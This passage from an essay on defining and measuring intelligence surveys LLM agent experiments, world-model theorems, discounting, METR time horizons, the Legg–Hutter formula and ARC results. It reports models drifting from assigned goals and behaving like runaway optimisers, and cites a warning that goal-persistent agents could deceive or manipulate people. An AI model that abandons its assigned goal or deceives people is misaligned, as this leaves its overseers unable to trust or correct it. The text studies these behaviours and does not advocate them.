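When managing two such quantities at once, both models sometimes drove one of them far beyond its target. In one run, GPT-4o mini managed both sensibly until about step 41, then kept adding to the second until it was more than 200 units too high. In another, it began increasing the amount it added by 5 units each time (15, 20, 25 and so on), with a few interruptions. By step 99 it was adding 325, and the second quantity was almost 11,000 above its target of 100, while the first was still within 6 units of its target. That step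 earned a reward of 325 for the addition and a penalty of over 100,000.

In another task, the models divided ten units per step between two totals, which started at 110 and 120. Each additional unit brought less reward as a total grew, and letting the totals drift apart incurred a penalty, so the best policy was to keep them about equal. In one run, Claude 3.5 Haiku put everything into the first total from step 11 on and finished with 1,076 and 154. By the reward formula, these totals earned about 254 over the whole run, whereas an equal split would have earned about 337. The penalty for imbalance on the last step alone was 460. Adding a hint about balance to the instructions improved the results but did not prevent such failures.

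In the remaining task, the models harvested a resource that grew back faster when more of it was left. Claude 3.5 Haiku tended to take too much. GPT-4o mini took too little, and in one run repeated the sequence 2, 3, 4 to the end, even after the stock had reached its maximum of 20. Under the regrowth formula, it could have taken 5 every time without shrinking the stock.

Pihlakas and Kuriakose compare these failures to the behaviour of a *runaway optimiser*, an agent that pursues one quantity without limit at the expense of everything else. Some runs had no such problem, and their paper prints only selected runs without overall failure rates, so it shows that the failures happen but not how often. Readers can work out the rates from the full logs, which Pihlakas and Kuriakose also released. To explain the failures, they suggest that the models may fall back on maximising when uncertain, add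 up rewards as if one could always substitute for another, drift after many repetitive steps, or copy the pattern of their own earlier answers.

Copying explains the models' choices better than maximising does. The instructions for the two-quantity task set no upper limit on an addition, so a maximising model could have replied with a million. GPT-4o mini instead went up in fives. Near the end of the other run, its additions to the second quantity counted down from 10 to 3 in steps of one, which a maximiser would not do. It wasn't maximising in the harvesting run either, where it repeated 2, 3, 4 and left most of the available resource untouched. Claude's choice of ten units to one total and none to the other is more ambiguous, because a maximiser and a copier would both continue it.

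If this is right, the models had stopped using the information about their old goal rather than acquired a new one. This matters for the definition of intelligence because an agent that has changed its goal may still be choosing well by its new standard, but an agent that continues a pattern regardless of the results is no longer making decisions in the sense the decision reading requires.

*Inherited Goal Drift* (2026) tested a related kind of drift in a simulated stock-trading job. It found that recent models generally kept to their assigned goal more reliably than earlier ones, but could still drift when the conversation they were given already contained drifting behaviour. When the instructions changed from making profits to an environmental goal, models in the GPT and Gemini 2.5 Flash families switched immediately, while other families varied. More explicit instructions helped some models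 resist drift. The models only had to follow one goal at a time, though, so their success doesn't show that they could hold two quantities steady for a hundred steps.

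## What long-term goals demand

Over a hundred steps, even small error rates matter a great deal. An agent that gets each step right 99% of the time completes 100 steps without a mistake only about 37% of the time, because 0.99^100 is about 0.37. An agent that is right 99.9% of the time succeeds on about 90% of its attempts. The first agent has an even chance of completing 69 steps without a mistake, and the second about 690.

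These figures apply when errors are independent and the agent can't repair them. Suppose the first agent notices 90% of its mistakes and gets a second try at each of those steps. It then completes 100 steps about 90% of the time, almost as often as the agent that makes a tenth as many mistakes.

A thermostat can keep a room warm for years without predicting anything, because it corrects the temperature whenever it drifts. Similarly, a walker heading for a mountain they can see only needs to keep correcting their course. This doesn't work if the target is out of sight. A walker in fog whose compass is wrong by one degree will be about 17 metres off course after a kilometre and 170 metres off after ten, with no way of noticing.

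The student who wants to be a doctor is more like the walker in the fog. They have to pass chemistry, get into medical school, finish the degree and find a training post. If each stage has an 80% chance of success once the earlier ones are complete, the whole plan has a 41% chance. A student who estimates 90% for each stage will think the plan has a 66% chance. An error of 10 percentage points in each forecast becomes an error of 25 points for the whole plan, and the student may not find out for ten years.

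### Goals with many parts

A goal with a longer horizon, or a larger cognitive light cone in Levin's terms, seems to need a more accurate world model. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel et al., 2025) proves a precise version of this claim.

Their environment has a finite number of states, such as a robot's possible positions in a building. At each step the agent takes one of at least two actions. The probability of each possible next state depends only on the present state and the action, and it never changes. The agent always knows which state it is in, and it can get from any state to any other. In this setting, a world model is a list of these probabilities that is accurate to within some margin.

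The simplest goals are to be in a certain state or take a certain action, either now, at the next step or eventually. A sequential goal puts several of these in order, and a composite goal lets the agent choose between sequences. The depth *n* of a goal is the number of sub-goals in its longest sequence. For example, someone might tell a maintenance robot to fix a machine or else find an engineer and report the fault. Fixing the machine takes a series of actions that must each have the right result, so it is a deep goal. Finding and alerting the engineer is a single "eventually" goal, so it has a depth of 1 however long it takes the robot to reach the engineer.

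The agent is a policy that receives a goal and everything that has happened so far. It has a failure rate of δ if, for every goal up to depth *n*, its chance of success is at least (1 − δ) times the best possible chance. If the best possible agent would succeed half the time, an agent with a δ of 0.1 succeeds at least 45% of the time.

An observer can find out what the agent's policy implies about one probability by giving the agent an either-or question. Suppose a door opens on 30% of the robot's pushes. The robot will push it 25 times, coming back to the door after each push, but first it has to raise one arm. If it raises the left arm, it succeeds when the door opens at most *k* times, and if it raises the right arm, it succeeds when the door opens more than *k* times. Nothing the robot does later affects how often the door opens, so it should raise the arm that matches the more likely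 result.

When *k* is 6, the chance of at most 6 openings is 34%, so the robot should raise its right arm. When *k* is 7, the chance of at most 7 openings is 51%, so it should raise its left arm. An observer who asks about every value of *k* sees the robot change arms at 7 and estimates the probability as 7/25, or 28%. A robot with a failure rate of 0.1 could choose the wrong arm when *k* is 7, where the two results are almost equally likely, but not when *k* is 6 or 8. It would change arms at 7 or 8, giving an estimate of 28% or 32%.

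Richens and colleagues prove that if the true probability is *P*, the error in such an estimate is at most

√(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

A question about *N* pushes has a depth of 2*N* + 1. The table gives the largest possible error when *P* is 0.5.

| Depth of goals | Pushes | Failure rate 0.1 | Failure rate 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | none | 0.75 | no limit |
| 51 | 25 | 0.11 | 0.32 |
| 501 | 250 | 0.03 | 0.10 |

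The first row is trivial, because a goal of depth 2 has no room for even one push, and a guess of 0.5 is never off by more than 0.5. The last column is more surprising, because an agent that succeeds only a tenth as often as the best possible agent on long enough goals must still have fairly accurate information about the door.

Rare events are an exception. If the door opened once in a thousand pushes, the error bound at depth 501 with a failure rate of 0.1 would be about 0.002, twice the probability of the door opening. The agent could treat the event as impossible and still meet the standard. An agent can therefore be good at very long tasks without having learned about a rare disaster.

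### Goals for the next step only

Richens and colleagues also considered agents whose goals all concern the next step. They proved that the choices of such an agent place no limits on any of the environment's probabilities, even if the agent always chooses perfectly. If such a robot pushes a door instead of kicking it, pushing must work at least as often as kicking. But the robot would make the same choice whether pushing worked 90% of the time and kicking 60%, or pushing 2% and kicking 1%. It needs only a list of the best action for each immediate goal.

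This helps explain why Brooks's robots could cross an office with reactions alone, while a robot looking for a charger it can't see may need more.

Neither result covers a goal like "Reach the charger eventually", which may take a thousand steps but has only one sub-goal, so its depth is one. The first theorem gives no useful bound at that depth, and the second applies only to goals that the agent must achieve at the next step. A robot might reach every charger in a building by always following the left-hand wall, without being able to predict where each turn leads.

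### A model in the policy

An observer can attribute beliefs to a doorstop, and Richens and colleagues point out that one can use Savage's theorem to attribute them to an agent that acts at random. Their result is stronger because the probabilities recovered from an agent's policy have to match the real environment. If the policy implied that a door opens 80% of the time when it doesn't, the agent would fail at too many goals.

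Even so, the policy contains the model only as information. Zhu notes that people now use "world model" for many things, from video generators to policies that contain a model implicitly, and the theorem concerns the implicit kind. Richens and colleagues acknowledge that the theorem doesn't show that the agent plans with its model. A table of the right answers would satisfy the theorem, as it would the one about causal models. For the door, the table would have 26 entries, one for each value of *k* from 0 to 25, and would change from "right" to "left" at 7, which is a clumsy way of writing "about 28%". But changing the table would affect only the robot's answers to those questions. If the robot instead used a single estimate for everything, changing that estimate would also affect whether it tried the door in a fire.

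Richens and colleagues tested a simplified version of their procedure on simulated agents in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. Each agent had learned from between 500 and 10,000 random steps. Using goals up to depth 600, the procedure recovered probabilities with an average error of 0.155 from the least experienced agents and 0.031 from the most experienced. For the most experienced agents, the error was 0.066 at depth 10 and 0.032 at depth 100, so going beyond 100 hardly helped. The remaining error presumably came mostly from what the agents themselves had not learned. The procedure worked even though all the agents failed completely at some goals, which meant the theorem guaranteed nothing about them.

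These agents planned with an explicit world model, although the procedure had no access to it. The experiment therefore shows that an observer can recover a model from an agent's choices. It doesn't test whether an agent built without a model will acquire one, and only the proof supports the claim that it will.

The proof also assumes a much simpler world than the student's. Medicine will change during the ten years it takes to become a doctor, while the door's probability stays at 30%. Richens and colleagues think more realistic environments would only make the agent's task harder. Where an agent can't learn a good enough model in advance, they expect it will have to learn as it goes, at whatever speed the environment allows. They also point out that an agent can meet all their conditions without knowing which of two simultaneous changes caused the other. Adapting to a changed environment,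 as the barometer's owner had to, requires knowing this.

### Chance and hidden states

Real agents often act partly at random and rarely observe everything that matters. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to both cases.

An agent that randomises can reveal less, because it sometimes raises the wrong arm on questions it could have answered correctly. For a probability of 0.5 and a failure rate of 0.1, the error can be as large as 0.19 with 25 pushes and 0.05 with 250. The failure rate also has to be below one half, because an agent that tossed a coin to decide which arm to raise would always do at least half as well as the best agent, and its choices would reveal nothing.

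The result for hidden states is stranger because it applies even if every state looks the same to the agent. Such an agent can raise an arm and then wander at random, and it will come across the door and push it often enough without realising it. It only needs to know which outcome is more likely. This works because the goals are about the true states, so the agent can achieve a goal without knowing it. Cifuentes points out that if the goals were about the agent's observations, an agent that always observed the same thing could be perfect without knowing anything about its environment. The result might also fail if the agent had to hurry.

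Cifuentes shows that much simpler questions are enough when the agent chooses perfectly. The observer can ask whether the robot would rather bet on the door opening on one push or staying shut on several pushes in a row. If the door opens 30% of the time, it is less likely to open on one push than to stay shut for three (34%), but more likely to open on one push than to stay shut for four (24%). From those two answers, the observer can infer that the probability of the door opening is between about 28% and 32%.

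These theorems give good reason to include prediction in a definition of intelligence, at least for agents that can pursue many multi-part goals. They do not show that prediction is enough to pursue such goals.

### A preference that reverses

Suppose someone can have $100 on day 30 or $110 on day 31. On day 0 they prefer the $110, because one more day hardly matters after a month. On day 30 they change their mind and take the $100. They knew both amounts and both dates all along, and may even have predicted that they would change their mind.

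Psychologists describe this pattern as *hyperbolic discounting*, in which the present value of a future reward is

value = amount / (1 + k × days of delay)

and *k* is a measure of impatience. With a *k* of 0.2, the two payments have these values.

| Day | $100 on day 30 | $110 on day 31 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 14.3 | 15.3 |
| 25 | 50.0 | 50.0 |
| 30 | 100.0 | 91.7 |

Keramati and Gutkin's theory multiplies a reward by the same factor for every step of delay, so a preference between two rewards never reverses as they get closer. If the factor is 0.9 a day, $110 tomorrow is worth $99 today, so on day 30 and on every day before it, the person prefers the $100. A more patient person, with a factor of 0.95, always prefers the $110.

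Unlike the smoker who lights a cigarette against their own better judgement, the hyperbolic discounter chooses on each day what they most want that day. Under the decision reading, no single choice is a failure. But on day 0 the discounter would pay up to about $1 to commit to the later payment, and on day 30 they would pay up to about $8 to get out of the commitment. Someone could sell them both the commitment and the release, collect up to about $9, and leave them where they would have been anyway. This counts as a failure only if the decision reading is applied to a policy for the whole month instead of to each choice separately.

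### Intentions

The philosopher Michael Bratman argued in *Intention, Plans, and Practical Reason* (1987) that people carry out long projects with the help of intentions, which he distinguished from both beliefs and desires. A student who wants to be a doctor may still be weighing that desire against other considerations, but one who intends to be a doctor has settled the question and can move on to working out how. The intention gives the student a reason to look for a chemistry course and to turn down a summer job that clashes with the course.

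People also don't constantly reconsider their intentions. A student who intends to study medicine doesn't compare it with law again every morning. Bratman argued that leaving most intentions alone can be reasonable, even though it sometimes keeps a person on a worse course, because people have limited time to deliberate and need to coordinate with others and with their own later selves. The habit should have limits; for example, failing chemistry twice would be a good reason for the student to reconsider.

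Compounding error is another reason for the habit. Suppose a passing mood makes the student abandon medicine on 1% of the occasions when they reconsider it. Over ten years, they have a 30% chance of keeping to the plan if they reconsider every month, and a 90% chance if they reconsider once a year. Similarly, someone who decides on day 0 to wait for the $110 will get it only if they don't reconsider after day 25.

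An agent that observes, predicts and chooses the best action afresh at every step doesn't need intentions if thinking takes no time or effort, its preferences are stable and its forecasts don't change without reason. It would reach the same plan each time unless it learned something new. No person meets all these conditions, and probably no machine does either. A definition that covers long-term goals should therefore account for persistence as well as prediction. The easiest way to do this is to rate how an agent does over a whole task.

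### Solving and planning

Hochberg (2024), in *A Theory of Intelligences*, separates the skills needed for a single step from those needed for a long route. *Solving* means resolving the uncertainty at one sub-goal, such as finding a good move in chess. *Planning* means dividing a complex goal into sub-goals and choosing a good path through them. Hochberg combines the two as

intelligence = solving × (α + β × planning)

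where α and β are positive weights that add up to 1. Solving is the share of the useful information at each sub-goal that the agent actually gains, weighted by how much that sub-goal contributes to the final goal. Planning compares the information available along the chosen path with the information along the best one.

Suppose one student masters 90% of every course they take but chooses courses only half as well as possible. Another chooses perfectly but masters only half of each course. With equal weights, the first student scores 0.68 and the second 0.50. If planning, here the choice of courses, has a weight of 0.95, the first scores 0.47 and the second is ahead with 0.50. Hochberg admits that any such weighting is arbitrary.

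Someone who plans perfectly but solves nothing scores zero. Hochberg thinks solving must have evolved before planning, because a sequence of sub-goals is useless to an animal that can't achieve any of them. The theorem about immediate goals fits this order well, since a creature that solved only the next step would not need to know any probabilities.

The formula is harder to apply outside simple settings because an assessor has to know the best possible path, which is feasible in a maze but hardly ever in a career. The resulting score also doesn't show how the agent chose its path or why it stayed on it. Hochberg adds that a good planner may change the goal, and that settling for a good enough result can be the most intelligent outcome. A student who switches from surgery to general practice after a year on the wards may be planning well, so a measure of persistence has to distinguish sensibly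 changing a goal from losing track of it.

### How long a task can AI agents finish?

Researchers who study AI agents usually measure something simpler. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, times people on a set of mostly software tasks, then estimates the task length at which a model succeeds half the time. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) lists some of the results.

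| Model | Length of task for a human programmer |
|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | about 30 seconds |
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 4 minutes |
| o1 (December 2024) | 40 minutes |
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | 3 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 12 hours |

The last estimate is very uncertain, ranging from 5 to 66 hours, because the model solved some of the hardest tasks in the set. METR (2026) had recently enlarged the set to 228 tasks, but only 31 of them took people eight hours or more.

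METR added longer and more open-ended tasks in November 2026, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). In *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, Faisal (2026) reports that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of the tasks they can finish is doubling roughly every 3.6 months.

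METR's "time horizon" measures how much human work a task contains, not how far ahead an agent's goals reach. A model may finish a week's worth of human work in an afternoon. A 50% success rate is also too low for many purposes. If an agent completed 40-hour tasks half the time, and its failures were independent and spread evenly over each task, it would succeed 80% of the time only on tasks of up to about 13 hours, and 99% of the time only on tasks of up to about 35 minutes.

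In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin objects that the human times come from a small group of METR's peers and that the tasks are unrealistic. A computer can score all of the tasks automatically, none involves other agents, and few require care with a limited resource. Few are unforgiving of mistakes, which matters because an agent that can repair its errors will get much further than one that can't.

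Figures from actual work are lower. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how often agents completed the company's own research tasks without help. From March to October 2026, their success rate rose from 23% to 46% on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* uses the company's data to argue that benchmarks greatly overstate the length of real tasks that agents can finish, and that the gap is growing.

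The OpenAI figures also suggest that compounding error is only part of the problem. If errors were independent and could not be corrected, doubling the length of a task would square the success rate, so a rate of 46% would fall to 21%, but the actual rate fell only to 35%. Either the agents corrected some of their mistakes, or they failed many tasks for reasons that had little to do with length. The kind of work clearly made a difference, since agents succeeded on 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs but only 25% of those that involved writing code to run finished models.

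Work that requires judgement was harder still. METR asked models to design new evaluations, and its staff considered none of the evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. One likely reason is that developers train models by rewarding success, which is easy when a computer can check the answer at once. It is much harder when the task is choosing a research direction because, as with the student's choice of career, nobody may know for years whether the choice was right.

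### Keeping to an assigned goal

An agent that can do each part of a long task may still lose sight of the task's purpose. *Technical Report* (2025) measured *goal drift* in language models, meaning how far agents moved away from their assigned goal, over more than 100,000 tokens (the fragments of words that such models read and write). All the agents drifted more when they had to adapt over a long period while something in the environment pushed them towards a different goal. The amount of drift differed greatly between more and less capable models.

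The study also looked for drift in agents that had pursued another goal as a means to their own. A medical student who starts tutoring to pay their fees might end up running a tutoring business. This is drift if they just kept accepting pupils and never thought about medicine again, but a change of mind if they compared the two careers and preferred tutoring. An observer who sees only the tutoring business can't tell which happened, but telling the student that their fees are now paid would be a useful test.

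*Inherited Goal Drift* found that newer agents often inherited drift from weaker ones, and that how well a model obeyed higher-priority instructions over lower-priority ones poorly predicted whether it would drift. This makes sense, because obeying the right instruction when two conflict is a different skill from noticing that earlier actions no longer serve the goal.

Greater persistence would make an agent better at long tasks, including harmful ones. *Inherited Goal Drift* warns that the risk of AI agents deceiving or manipulating people is currently lower because they can't pursue a goal steadily for long, so an agent that never drifted from its goal would pose a greater risk.

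## Scoring success, learning and the use of limited resources

Rating an agent over whole tasks requires choosing the tasks, deciding how much early results count compared with later ones, and combining the results into one score. Legg and Hutter made all these choices in a single formula that measures intelligence as success across a wide range of environments.

### The formula, term by term

An agent's *universal intelligence* is

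Υ(π) = sum over μ of 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

Here π is the agent's policy and μ is an environment. The sum covers every environment a computer could simulate, including random ones, such as a coin-tossing game, if a program can compute their probabilities.

V(π, μ) is the total reward that agent π can expect in environment μ, on a scale from 0 to 1. The formula represents goals through this reward, since an environment can give reward for winning a game or solving a puzzle. Because V is an average over everything that might happen, a lucky win doesn't raise it.

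Adding up rewards requires deciding how much early rewards count compared with later ones. Suppose one agent quickly finds a way to earn 0.9 per step. Another explores for 80 steps, earning 0.2 each time, and then earns 1.0 per step. After 100 steps the first agent has 90 and the second has 36. The second catches up at step 640, and after 1,000 steps it leads by 936 to 900. Discounting later rewards would settle which agent scores higher, but any fixed discount also limits how far ahead an agent plans. With a factor of 0.95 per step, an agent hardly plans more than 20 steps ahead, and some tasks need more. Legg and Hutter instead include only environments whose total reward can never exceed 1, so each environment determines how much an early reward is worth compared with a late one.

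K(μ) is the environment's *Kolmogorov complexity*, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. A string of a trillion zeros has low complexity because a short program can print it, but for a trillion random digits, almost certainly no program much shorter than the digits themselves can print them. Each extra bit of complexity halves an environment's weight in the sum.

Legg and Hutter chose this weighting because of Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest hypothesis that fits the evidence. Someone who sees 2, 4, 6, 8 in an intelligence test should give 10 as the next number. The formula 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 also gives 2, 4, 6 and 8 for *k* = 1 to 4, but it gives 58 for *k* = 5. An agent that expects simple patterns will do well in simple environments, so giving those environments more weight rewards it for following Occam's razor.

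Suppose there were only three environments, and two agents had these results.

| Environment | Complexity | Weight | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 2 bits | 1/4 | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| Second | 3 bits | 1/8 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| Third | 5 bits | 1/32 | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| Weighted total | | | 0.253 | 0.253 |

The agents tie, although B's plain average is 0.73 and A's is 0.40. A does badly in two of the three environments but makes up for it in the simplest one.

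This weighting also gives Deep Blue a very low score, because chess is one fairly complex environment among infinitely many and Deep Blue can do nothing in the others. Legg and Hutter rank it below a crude learner that keeps a table of which rewards followed which actions and usually repeats the action that has brought the best rewards.

Looking ahead raises the score further. In another of their examples, an agent at the bottom of a playground slide can rest for a small reward or climb for none. If it climbs, it slides down on the next step and gets 16 times the reward that resting would have given on that step. An agent that considers only the next reward usually stays at the bottom, while one that adds up the next two will climb.

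### The agent with the highest score

Hutter had already described the agent that maximises this formula, which he called AIXI. It first gives each environment a probability based on the same weights, so simpler environments are more likely. As observations come in, it lowers the probability of environments that fit them badly. It then considers every possible course of future actions and observations, and takes the action with the highest expected total reward.

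AIXI is the agent the decision reading describes, with no limit on computation. The formula doesn't include prediction, and a table listing AIXI's action for every possible history would get the same score. Still, Legg and Hutter use prediction to specify the best possible agent, which supports the idea that prediction is the natural means to success across many environments.

Nobody can build AIXI, because no program can work out the Kolmogorov complexity of everything it is given. Even if one could, calculating future rewards would take far too long. The formula can't be computed for the same reasons, so Legg and Hutter present it as a definition and not as a test. They also don't know how well a person would score. Much of the human brain is specialised for handling information from human senses, and they suggest that some learning programs might do about as well as people in environments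 where this specialisation doesn't help. If so, the formula would do badly on Carnap's first criterion, closeness to ordinary use.

### The choice of programming language

The length of a program depends on the language it is written in. Suppose that in a different language, the first environment took 3 bits to describe and the second took 2. A's score would fall to 0.166 and B's would rise to 0.291, even though the agents themselves were the same.

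Legg and Hutter call the language the *reference machine*. They note that a program can translate one language into another, so switching languages can't raise any complexity by more than the translator's length. Even a 10-bit translator, however, can change a weight by a factor of 1,024. Legg and Hutter expect the choice between simple languages to matter little for very capable agents, but acknowledge that it can change how agents compare.

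Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, built a practical test along these lines. They generated random programs in a tiny language with eight basic symbols and used each program as an environment. Short programs turn up more often, so simple environments count for more without any further weighting. They discarded programs that took more than 1,000 steps to respond to an action. They ran each of the rest twice, once with its rewards reversed, so that an agent acting at random would score zero.

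Legg and Veness explain that the choice of language shapes the test. A language designed for handling lists would make list-like environments common, and one designed for logic would favour logical rules. Their own simple language was likely to produce abstract puzzles like those in IQ tests. A more complex language could include three-dimensional space and elementary physics, so that each problem's weight would roughly match how often it comes up in real life. That would make the score more informative about real agents, but someone would have to decide what real life is like, and the formula was meant to make such judgements unnecessary.

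In 2015 Jan Leike and Hutter showed that for any policy a computer can carry out, including doing nothing, there is a reference machine on which it scores almost as high as any agent can. They also showed that an AIXI built around a badly chosen reference machine can score close to the minimum on another. Such an AIXI might start with a near-certain prediction that any action except doing nothing will end all rewards forever. It would then do nothing, so it would never get evidence that the prediction was wrong.

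These machines are contrived, and nobody would choose one for a real test, but the example of A and B needed only a one-bit change in two environments. The formula ranks two agents the same way under all weights only when one does at least as well as the other in every environment and better in at least one. When each agent does better in some environments, the choice of language can decide which one scores higher.

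### Are simple worlds more likely?

Even if everyone agreed on a language, the weights would still favour simple environments. Dominitz and Manski (2025), in *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence*, welcome the attempt to connect intelligence with good decisions but reject this preference for simplicity. They know of no serious reason to believe that simple environments are more likely than complex ones, and point out that simple and complex things exist together throughout nature, as when molecules form cells and cells form mammals. They accept that simplicity matters in choosing an algorithm because it can save computing time, but this doesn't make a simple hypothesis true.

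Missing data, their own subject, is a good example. Recent election polls in the United States commonly get answers from fewer than 2% of the people they contact. Suppose 2% answer a poll, and 52% of those support a candidate. Without any information about the other 98%, the candidate's support among everyone contacted could be anywhere from about 1% to 99%. Contacting ten times as many people would not narrow this range unless a larger share of them answered. The simple assumption that the people who didn't answer are like those who did gives 52%, but its simplicity is not evidence that it is true.

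Dominitz and Manski prefer to list the states the world might be in and discard any action that another action beats or equals in every state. Several actions usually remain, and Dominitz and Manski hold that no way of choosing between them is uniquely best. Their approach would leave A and B in the table above unranked.

Legg and Hutter could fairly reply that a single score needs some weighting of environments. There are infinitely many environments, so for the weights to add up to a finite total, all but a finite number of them must be tiny. Very complex environments therefore have to count for little on average. But this doesn't explain why each extra bit of complexity should halve the weight, and an agent that scores well because of that choice may do badly in a world that doesn't match it.

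### Counting better outcomes

A different approach is to look at the results an agent achieves and ask how hard they would be to get by chance. In *Measuring Optimization Power*, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed ranking all possible outcomes by how much the agent prefers them, then counting those at least as good as the one it achieved. In bits, the agent's *optimization power* is

−log₂ (outcomes at least as good / all outcomes)

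If there are 1,024 equally likely outcomes and the agent gets one of the best 8, the fraction is 1/128 and the agent has exerted at least 7 bits. A random choice would do as well about once in 128 tries. Twenty bits correspond to a result that chance produces about once in a million tries.

This measure requires a way of counting outcomes, though not a list of environments or a programming language. Suppose someone notices that each of the best 8 outcomes comes in two versions and counts the versions separately. There are now 16 good outcomes out of 1,032, so the same achievement is worth only about 6 bits. A single result can also be luck. Someone who wins a lottery at odds of one in 14 million gets almost 24 bits, so measuring skill requires averaging over many attempts.

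*Towards Measures of Optimisation*, a later review of such measures, compares outcomes with a default, such as what would have happened if the agent had not acted. An agent scores lower when good outcomes were likely without it. If one of the best 8 outcomes would have happened half the time without the agent, achieving one of them scores only 1 bit.

To use the measure, we also have to know what the agent wants. If an observer infers the goal only from the outcome, any outcome can count as a success. A stone that rolls down a hill and stops in one of 1,024 places scores 10 bits if we decide afterwards that this exact place was its goal.

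### Measuring without knowing the goal

Legg and Hutter's formula avoids this problem by setting the goal, but it then undervalues agents that pursue a different one. A brilliant chess player who is trying to lose will score low in an environment that rewards winning.

One way around this is to look at instrumental goals that almost any final goal would require. Someone who wants to open a restaurant and someone who wants to open a clinic both need money, premises and reliable staff. An observer who doesn't know either person's final goal can still see how well each gets those things. On this proposal, an agent is intelligent to the extent that it tends to achieve these instrumental goals, so a single unlucky failure doesn't count against it.

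This proposal works best for agents with large and distant goals. A very impatient agent has little reason to build up resources, however clever it is, and someone answering one exam question needs no money or staff. The proposal also risks confusing intelligence with power, because a person who inherits a fortune starts with much of what other people are trying to get. An observer would have to compare people who started with similar means, or measure only what each person added.

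### Faster than a random walk

Chis-Ciure and Levin, in *Cognition All the Way Down 2.0*, apply the comparison with chance to living things. They define intelligence as *search efficiency*,

K = log₁₀ (cost of a random search / cost of the agent's search)

where the cost can be time, energy or anything else the search uses up. (This K has nothing to do with Kolmogorov complexity.) An agent that does no better than chance gets 0, and each additional point means that its search is ten times cheaper.

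Their first example is the amoeba *Dictyostelium*, which follows a chemical trail to food about ten cell lengths away, or a tenth of a millimetre. Based on how fast the cell wanders without a trail, they estimate that a random walk to the food would take about 17,500 seconds, or nearly five hours. Following the trail takes about 100 seconds. The amoeba is therefore about 175 times faster than chance, which gives a K of about 2.2. Another common formula for random walks halves the random-walk time, which lowers K by only 0.3.

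The measure is much less stable when nobody knows what a random search would involve. A flatworm placed in a barium solution loses its head, then in 37 days grows a new one that tolerates barium. Chis-Ciure and Levin suppose that the worm has to find the right combination of ten genes from 2,700 that respond to barium, and calculate a K of about 21. If it needed only five genes, the same calculation would give a K of about 9, so changing the assumed number of genes changes the result by 12 points, or a factor of a trillion.

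The flatworm may also not be searching in the way the calculation requires. If evolution has equipped it with a general response to damaged ion channels, it starts with most of the answer. The amoeba likewise reacts to a trail, and Chis-Ciure and Levin estimate that it looks about a third of a second ahead. Search efficiency is a reasonable measure of success, but a high score doesn't show that an agent makes good decisions by predicting. Showing that would require comparing the agent with the best reaction available to it, not with a random walk.

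### Should effort count?

Search efficiency takes account of the resources used to achieve success, whereas Legg and Hutter deliberately leave computing resources out of their definition. They argue that adding a limit on resources is either unnecessary or wrong. If every real agent has limited resources, the definition doesn't need to mention them. If someone found a vastly more powerful way of computing, it would be odd to deny that the resulting machines were intelligent just because they had so much computing power. They also argue that if a rat could learn and solve problems as well as a human, we wouldn't call it more intelligent than a person just for having a smaller brain.

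The AI researcher Pei Wang took the opposite view in 1995. Legg and Hutter quote his definition of intelligence as an agent's ability "to adapt to its environment with insufficient knowledge and resources." By this definition, AIXI isn't intelligent. It lacks knowledge at first, but it has unlimited time and memory, so unlike a person choosing a career, it never has to decide which possibilities to ignore. Wang's definition also excludes the perfect chess table, which doesn't adapt.

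The rat example is convincing about brain size but not about every resource. Most people would call a student who masters a subject from ten examples more intelligent than one who needs ten thousand. Legg and Hutter's formula partly reflects this, because an agent that learns slowly misses rewards while it is learning. They call a fast learner "data efficient". Their formula accounts for how much experience an agent needs, but not how much computation. It would give two students the same score if both learned from the same ten lessons, even if one then had to think for a year before answering each question.

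One compromise is to use expected utility and count the resources an agent uses only when using them matters to the agent. The 80% forecast raised the walker's expected utility by 0.64. If the time and effort of getting the forecast lowered it by 0.7, a good decision-maker would do without the forecast. Time spent thinking counts in the same way, since a driver who takes so long to find the best manoeuvre that the car crashes has decided badly. This compromise leaves out costs that fall on someone else, such as the electricity bill a company pays to run its AI system.

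### Skill and the price of skill

François Chollet defines intelligence by how efficiently a learner acquires new skills. He argued in 2019 that skill at a task is weak evidence of intelligence by itself, because developers can produce it with built-in knowledge or huge amounts of practice. His definition therefore takes into account a system's prior knowledge, its experience and how different the new tasks are from those it has met before. Under this definition, a chess program doesn't become more intelligent when it plays another million games and improves a little.

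Chollet's ARC tests put this into practice with puzzles that are new to the test-taker. In the first two versions, each puzzle shows a few examples of a coloured grid changing into another, and the test-taker has to find the rule and apply it to a new grid. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) reports that two people scored 97% and 98% on the private puzzles of the first version. For the second version, ARC-AGI-2, between 2 and 10 members of the public tried each puzzle and at least two solved it. Some people can therefore solve each puzzle, but a typical person might not be able to solve them all.

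The third version is ARC-AGI-3, the set of puzzle games without instructions. Chollet (2026) reported that the best AI systems scored below 1% in March. Scores then rose very quickly. ARC Prize reports results from July in *Claude Opus 5* (2026) and from September in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, reports two teams' winning scores in December's contest.

| System, 2026 | ARC-AGI-2 | ARC-AGI-3 |
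|---|---|---|
| Best AI systems in March | not given | below 1% |
| Claude Opus 5, July | 90.4% | 30.2% |
| GPT-6 Astra with its own notes, September | not given | 62.7% |
| GPT-6 Astra with stored reasoning, September | not given | 99.9% |
| Contest winners, December | 91.25% | 72.56% |

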